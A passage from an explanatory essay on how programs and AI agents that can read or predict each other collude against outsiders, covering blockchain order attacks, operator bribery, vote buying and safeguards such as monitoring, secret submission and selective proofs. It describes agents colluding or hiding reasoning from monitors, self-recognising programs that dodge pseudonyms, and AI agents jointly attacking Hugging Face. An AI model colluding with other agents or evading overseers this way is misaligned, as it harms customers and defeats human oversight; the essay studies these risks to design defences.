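There is good evidence that traders lose money because programs can see their orders. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful attacks on major networks that are built on top of Ethereum and keep pending orders private. Accidents on Ethereum itself provide a more direct test. The network sometimes discards a block of transactions after other computers have seen it, which exposes orders that had been private. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 such orders, and programs then attacked 2,875 of them, about 5 percent.

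Some of the orders exposed in these accidents later appeared in Ethereum's public queue, where many programs competed to profit by attacking them.

| | Order never reached the public queue | Order reached the public queue |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit before fees | $271 | $203 |
| Share taken by fees | 11% | 76% |
| Median profit after fees | $37 | $0.01 |

Competition among the programs moved most of the profit into fees, which go partly to operators, but it did much less to reduce what the programs took from traders. The researchers could put a monetary value on fewer than half of these attacks, and the two groups of orders may have differed in other ways.

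Programs can also exploit traders whose orders they can't see. On the Base blockchain, three accounts spent similar amounts about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. A program learned the pattern and traded before and after them.

In all these attacks, the program can predict the trader, but not vice versa. One program can carry out the attack alone, so it needs no agreement with anyone.

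#### Harm from commitments

Other kinds of harm depend on an operator's cooperation. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two cars at a junction follow a random signal, and each gets an average payoff of about 4.3. A driver who bribes whoever runs the signal can always go first and get 7, while the other gets 2. The second driver can't easily prove that anything is wrong, because a random signal could produce the same result by chance.

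On Solana, some operators seem to have made attacks easier. Until March 2024, a service showed trading programs some orders on their way to operators who had joined it. In that period, half of all attacks happened during the turns of operators who had unusually many. The service then closed its feed, and organisations that direct deposits to operators withdrew support from those they blamed. By late 2025, that share had fallen to 2 percent. But programs still made about 20,000 attacks a day, mostly on users of a few trading apps, so they had probably found other ways to see orders. The figures don't show whether any operator had an agreement with a program's owner.

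A published program could also let strangers buy an operator's cooperation. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built contracts that hold a bribe and automatically pay any Ethereum operator that proves it did what the briber asked, so the briber and the operator don't need to trust each other. The researchers estimate that bribes of less than $334 could make operators discard a recent block, at the expense of people with transactions in it.

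This assumes that enough operators will take any bribe that pays more than honest work. By the researchers' formula, a briber with almost no voting weight would need operators who hold about 53 percent of the remaining weight to accept. The researchers showed that such contracts are possible but recorded no real losses from them.

### Legibility as a cause in the two cases

Contact between OpenAI's agents probably made the joint attack possible, but the agents hardly needed to verify what the others would do because they shared a goal. On blockchains, most of the measured harm comes from programs seeing or predicting what traders do. The ability to read each other matters more directly for the bribery contracts, which let a briber and an operator rely on each other in ways that harm everyone else, but the evidence for this comes from a demonstration.

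Neither case shows rivals using each other's code to sustain an agreement like the sellers' High price. The programs that attacked exposed orders in Ethereum's public queue would have earned more by agreeing to keep their fees low, yet they bid away most of their profit. There were 87 of them, and with that many sellers the response threshold in the simple market would be over 0.99. They may also have been unable to read much of each other's decision-making. On Tron, for example, 11 of the 12 attacking programs traded from ordinary accounts and stored no code of their own on the blockchain.

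Some programs did seem to cooperate closely. Six of the seven that attacked private orders on Ethereum took turns, each starting as another stopped. Nine on Tron divided up the market so that no two attacked trades in the same place. Heimbach and colleagues found that each group probably had a single owner. In both case reports, the closest coordination was among systems that shared an owner or a goal. A rule that only stopped rivals from reading each other's code would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or most of the traders' losses.

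## Safeguards that change who can see what

Courts usually act after customers have overpaid. Platforms and regulators could act earlier by changing what AI systems can learn about each other, or what outsiders can learn about the systems. In the two-seller market, the High price survives if each seller has at least a 0.4 chance of answering a betrayal. A safeguard can lower the sellers' actual chance, or it can raise the threshold by making the agreement less profitable or betrayal more profitable.

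People have long experience breaking up cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI systems.

| Measure against human cartels | Version for AI systems | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower an agent's score, remove its tools or exclude it from the market | Its owner can release a slightly changed copy with a clean record |
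| Leniency for those who report | Protect the first agent that breaks ranks and hands over its logs | Agents may file false reports, or take turns colluding and reporting |
| Monitoring | Record messages, prices and memory, and audit at random | Systems with similar training may act alike without colluding |
| Market design | Use sealed offers, delayed or combined data, and a mix of models | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
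| Governance | Separate overseers from operators, rotate them, and let people halt the system | Agents act much faster than people can review them |

Idowu and colleagues did not test these measures themselves, and much of the evidence they cite comes from simple simulations.

### Letting overseers see what the systems see

A regulator that can read the sellers' programs may catch an agreement that customers can't see. Suppose it has probability r of catching sellers who charge High, and each seller caught pays 12, half of the 24 that customers could claim under American law. A seller that undercuts pays nothing. Keeping to High is then worth 8 − 12r, so the response threshold rises to 0.4 + 2.4r. If the regulator catches one agreement in eight, the threshold is 0.7. If it catches more than one in four, the sellers can't sustain the High price even if they read each other perfectly.

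In the COLOSSEUM experiments, a monitor that could read a colluding pair's private channel removed most of the pair's advantage. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation of penalties by Chica and colleagues, in which simple learning programs set prices for competing platforms. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for high prices increased.

A firm has little reason to watch its own agent for collusion, because it usually shares the profit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore want marketplaces to make monitoring compulsory. They also want marketplaces to pool data from all participants and look for prices that move together, since no single firm can see the whole pattern. On the open internet, there is no marketplace between the agents, so nobody can require monitoring or pool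 the data.

Overseers can also read the reasoning that agents write down as they work. Reid and colleagues consider this the best tool available for spotting deception, but warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitors flag. Such training could teach agents to collude without leaving a written trace.

Publishing the programs could backfire, as publishing concrete prices did in Denmark, because rivals would also read the programs. If publication raised each seller's chance of answering a betrayal from 0.3 to 0.9, it would create the kind of agreement it was meant to expose. Giving a regulator confidential access avoids this problem, but customers then have to rely on the regulator.

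Overseers can get help from the sellers. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee in which an authority guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price. The authority pays only if rivals punish that seller by cutting their own prices. If the guarantee adds t to what a punished seller earns, the threshold becomes 2/(5 − t). It is 0.5 when t is 1, and no agreement can survive when t is above 3. Sellers who expect this would compete from the start, so the authority would never have to pay.

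But this rule depends on the authority seeing one price cut follow another. Programs that read each other would match a price cut in the same round, so both prices would be Low from the start, exactly as in ordinary competition. The authority would have to read the code to know which seller to compensate.

### Limiting what the systems learn about each other

A marketplace could accept each seller's program in secret and reveal it only after the sale. In a single round, neither seller could then respond to being undercut, so they could not sustain the High price.

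In repeated sales, delay is a much weaker safeguard. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each week that the market closes for good, and the sellers don't otherwise mind waiting for their money. The High price would survive unless a seller could undercut for at least 18 weeks before its rival found out. A seller that loses all its customers can guess why, so the marketplace would also have to hide sellers' own sales figures for that long, and few sellers could run a business without them.

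The marketplace could also deliberately introduce errors into what the sellers learn about each other, so that they sometimes mistake loyalty for betrayal and betrayal for loyalty. About 23 percent of readings would have to be wrong to break the agreement, and errors that frequent would also make the information useless for most honest purposes.

Combining data helps only if the result hides what matters. For example, knowing only whether all ten sellers' programs would charge High was enough to support an agreement among them.

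Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form lasting partnerships. This might stop agents from building trust over time, but it wouldn't stop CliqueBot, which recognises a copy of itself under any name.

They also recommend using a mix of models. If sellers reason from their similarity, a mix works when each seller thinks there is less than a 0.4 chance that its rival would switch from High to Low along with it. Lee's pricing experiments offer some support, since customers did best when every seller used a different model. But customers still lost heavily when Gemini and Claude sellers shared a market, so a mix alone doesn't guarantee that they are protected. Requiring a mix would also force some firms to use a model they thought was worse.

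Hiding information can even help sellers. Some cartels hid each member's sales figures from the others to remove the temptation to cheat, and petrol prices in Melbourne rose after Coles could no longer see its rivals' prices.

### Denying the systems proof

The secret ballot is the best-known example of a safeguard that prevents people from proving what they did. Voting in the United States was public until about the 1890s, according to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Anonymous Voting*. When votes are public, a candidate can pay people and check that they voted as promised. With a secret ballot, a voter can take the money and vote for somebody else, so candidates have little reason to pay.

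Vote buying is dangerous because each seller bears so little of the harm, as *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) explains. Suppose a policy would cost each of 1,000 voters $100, and each voter sees a 1 percent chance that their vote will decide the result. Selling that vote costs them only $1 on average, so a buyer could get a majority by paying 501 of them $2 each. The buyer would spend about $1,000 to cause $100,000 of harm.

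People who trade votes with each other face a similar problem to the two sellers. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion*, an online post, gives an example from a system in which the number of votes a person gets for a cause is the square root of the dollars they spend on it. Two friends have $100 each and care about different causes. If each spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If each splits the money equally between the two causes, each cause gets about 14.1. But if one friend splits as agreed and the other breaks the promise and spends the full $100 on their own cause, that cause gets about 17.1 votes and the other gets about 7.1.

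The response threshold for this trade is 0.41, almost the same as for the sellers. If neither friend can prove how they voted, neither can respond to a betrayal, and the trade fails.

#### Removing the receipts

Online elections made secrecy harder to protect. Designers gave voters receipts so they could check that the system had counted their votes. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that voters could show these receipts to someone buying votes. They presented the first protocols meant to let people verify an election without being able to prove how they had voted, a property called receipt-freeness.

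Hirt and Sako later found, in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, that one of these protocols, which shares the work among several authorities, did allow voters to prove how they had voted. Even specialists can therefore overlook a way of producing proof. Hirt and Sako's own scheme relies on a secret channel from the authorities to each voter.

A marketplace could treat pricing programs like secret ballots. Each seller would submit a program privately, could replace it until the sale began, and would receive no evidence of which version ran. A seller could still show its rival a program that charges High, but the rival would have no reason to believe that program was in use. The threshold would stay at 0.4, but the chance of answering a betrayal would fall to zero. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations would then apply, and only Both Low would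 be stable.

After the sale, however, the price itself shows whether the deal was kept. This safeguard therefore suits single dealings and hidden decisions better than repeated public sales. It would suit the maker and the checker, for example. The company could collect the checker's reports in private and also run random audits, so that a maker caught with a fault couldn't tell whether the checker or an audit had exposed it. A checker that took a reward for staying silent could then report the fault anyway.

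Election results can also reveal how individuals voted. In *B-Privacy*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that published totals often do this when people with larger holdings have more votes. For instance, if three people have 5, 3 and 1 votes and the total in favour is 8, only the person with 1 vote can have opposed the motion. When only a few AI agents take part in a decision, the outcome could expose each agent's choice just as easily.

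In a 2019 essay reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, accepts that nobody can stop people from offering side deals, but he wants to make them impossible to trust. A voter who sold the secret key that controls their vote could replace it without the buyer knowing, leaving the buyer with a key that did nothing.

Buterin also describes ways around this. Friends could sit on the same couch and vote together. A company that stored people's keys could secretly use them to vote, and nobody would notice because nobody can prove how anyone voted. A similar weakness would arise with AI sellers if one company hosted both their programs, since it could coordinate them without the marketplace knowing.

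#### Trusted hardware brings proof back

Some computer chips can prove to another machine which program they are running. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes how a vote buyer could use them. People would keep their voting keys inside a program that votes as the buyer wants, and the buyer would run a program that pays them automatically. Both sides could check the programs, so neither would have to trust the other.

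Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built the first working version in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). It buys votes in DAOs, organisations that make decisions by voting on a blockchain, and hides who sold them. The researchers did not consider it a current threat, because a few large holders often decide these votes and a briber could deal with them directly. They expected the danger to grow as voting power spread to more people.

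*Liquefaction* (2024) reports that existing designs for preventing vote buying and coercion did not account for keys locked up in this way, and that locking up keys effectively breaks all of those designs. AI sellers could use the same chips to prove which pricing program they were running. The chance that they would respond to a betrayal could then return to nearly 1, however much the marketplace hid.

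One possible defence is to make voters prove that they have unrestricted use of their keys, which Kelkar and colleagues call "complete knowledge". A seller would similarly have to prove that it could still change its program. Banning the chips instead would prevent a regulator from using them to check that a seller was running the program it had submitted for inspection.

### Proving one thing and hiding the rest

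A self-driving car may need to confirm that another car will brake for pedestrians, but it doesn't need information about how much that car's owner would pay for a parking space. Cryptography can let a system prove a chosen fact without revealing anything else. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has enough funds without disclosing its balance.

If the two sellers proved only that their programs met a safety rule, the threshold would stay at 0.4 and the proofs would not help them respond to a betrayal. This holds as long as either seller could change its pricing rule without affecting the proof.

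The sellers must not be free to choose what they prove. If they were, each could prove that its program charges High if the other's does, and keep everything else secret. They would then have the commitment they needed, and customers would know less than if the sellers had published their code.

Even a proof about safety could reveal too much if a seller published a digital fingerprint of the file to show which program the proof refers to. If two sellers' fingerprints matched, both would know they were running the same file, which is all CliqueBot needs. Mixing a random secret into each fingerprint would prevent this.

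Regulators could also ask each seller to prove that its pricing program never reads a rival's code. CliqueBot and DUPOC would both fail this test. Programs that passed could still react to past prices, but they could not respond to a rival's price cut until the next round.

There is little evidence for selective proofs. Reid and colleagues recommend them to prevent deception in negotiations, but do not test whether the proofs limit collusion. They note that the cryptographic standards exist, but that no widely trusted public service yet issues and checks such claims for AI agents.

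### Giving outsiders a say

An agent acting for the customers could pay the sellers to compete. If it paid each seller 3.5 for charging Low, undercutting would earn 13.5 when the rival didn't respond and 8.5 when it did. Both are more than the 8 a seller earns by keeping to High, so the agreement would collapse even if the sellers responded every time a rival undercut them. In the formula, the threshold would rise to 1.1, which no seller can reach.

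The customers would keep a surplus of 18 instead of 16, but they had 25 before the sellers could trust each other. Paying sellers to compete also rewards them for being able to collude, and might encourage sellers in other markets to gain the same ability.

Customers would pay less if they had a right to object. Reid and colleagues propose cooling-off periods before deals between agents become final, so that the people the agents work for can step in. For high-value deals, they also suggest named arbitrators and a cancellation period. These proposals are meant for the parties to the deal, but a marketplace could give customers the same rights. If the customers' agent could cancel any agreement it found, the threshold would stay at 0.4, but the High price would remain only when the agent missed the agreement.

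Cooling-off periods would also slow down many harmless deals, and two cars that meet at a junction can't wait for anyone to object. The periods also work only if outsiders understand what the agents have agreed, and outsiders might need their own AI delegate for that.

Somebody must also decide who speaks for the outsiders, because the sellers could register thousands of fake customers who all approve of the High price. Buterin argues that, without the right safeguards, any system that helps scattered people act together will also help those who are already organised, such as one person with many accounts. He expects criminals and hostile governments to forge even official documents if they gain enough from it, so stricter identity checks may not be enough.

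### Safe cooperation against the protection of outsiders

Limits on what systems can learn about each other also affect agreements that benefit the public. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service example, the public depends on two agents holding each other to a quality of 7. An agent that secretly drops to 6 gains only 1 but loses 9 if the other responds by dropping to 0. A marketplace that stopped all mutual inspection to protect the sellers' customers would also ruin this service.

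The best argument for letting systems read each other is that people need many of the agreements this makes possible, including some that prevent accidents. Also, a system can report only what it can see. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication might stop agents from reporting collusion they are part of, and could scatter the evidence that monitors need. But the tools that help agents deal honestly with each other often help them collude too. Reid and colleagues recommend enforceable promises, such as smart contracts, to prevent deception in negotiations, but the two sellers could use the same contracts to hold each other to High.

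The best argument for limits is that nobody can reliably sort good agreements from bad ones in advance. *Coordination, Good and Bad* makes this point about elections. The people who write the voting rules don't know whether a particular party will be good or bad, but they know that voting works reasonably well when people vote honestly and terribly when they can sell their votes. A general ban on selling votes is therefore better than deciding case by case which sales to allow. Some limits also block very little useful cooperation, since a checker has no legitimate reason to prove to a maker that it stayed silent. Where a bad agreement could cause permanent harm, as with the staple maker and the paperclip checker, people might reasonably give up a lot of useful cooperation to prevent it.

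Sometimes a limit can separate the two kinds of agreement. The response threshold for the service is only 0.1, because betrayal gains little and risks a lot. If each agent had a 0.25 chance of answering a betrayal, the service would keep its quality of 7, but the sellers' High price would collapse. This depends on how tempting betrayal is, not on who gets hurt. An agreement between two factories to dump waste in a river could also have a threshold of 0.1.

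Limiting what agents can read about each other can also make it easier for them to report each other. If agents can read each other's code, they can identify one that would report them and exclude it before it learns anything. The most useful witness could see what the others were doing without their knowing it would report them, and could reach a person privately. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face saw no easy way to do that.
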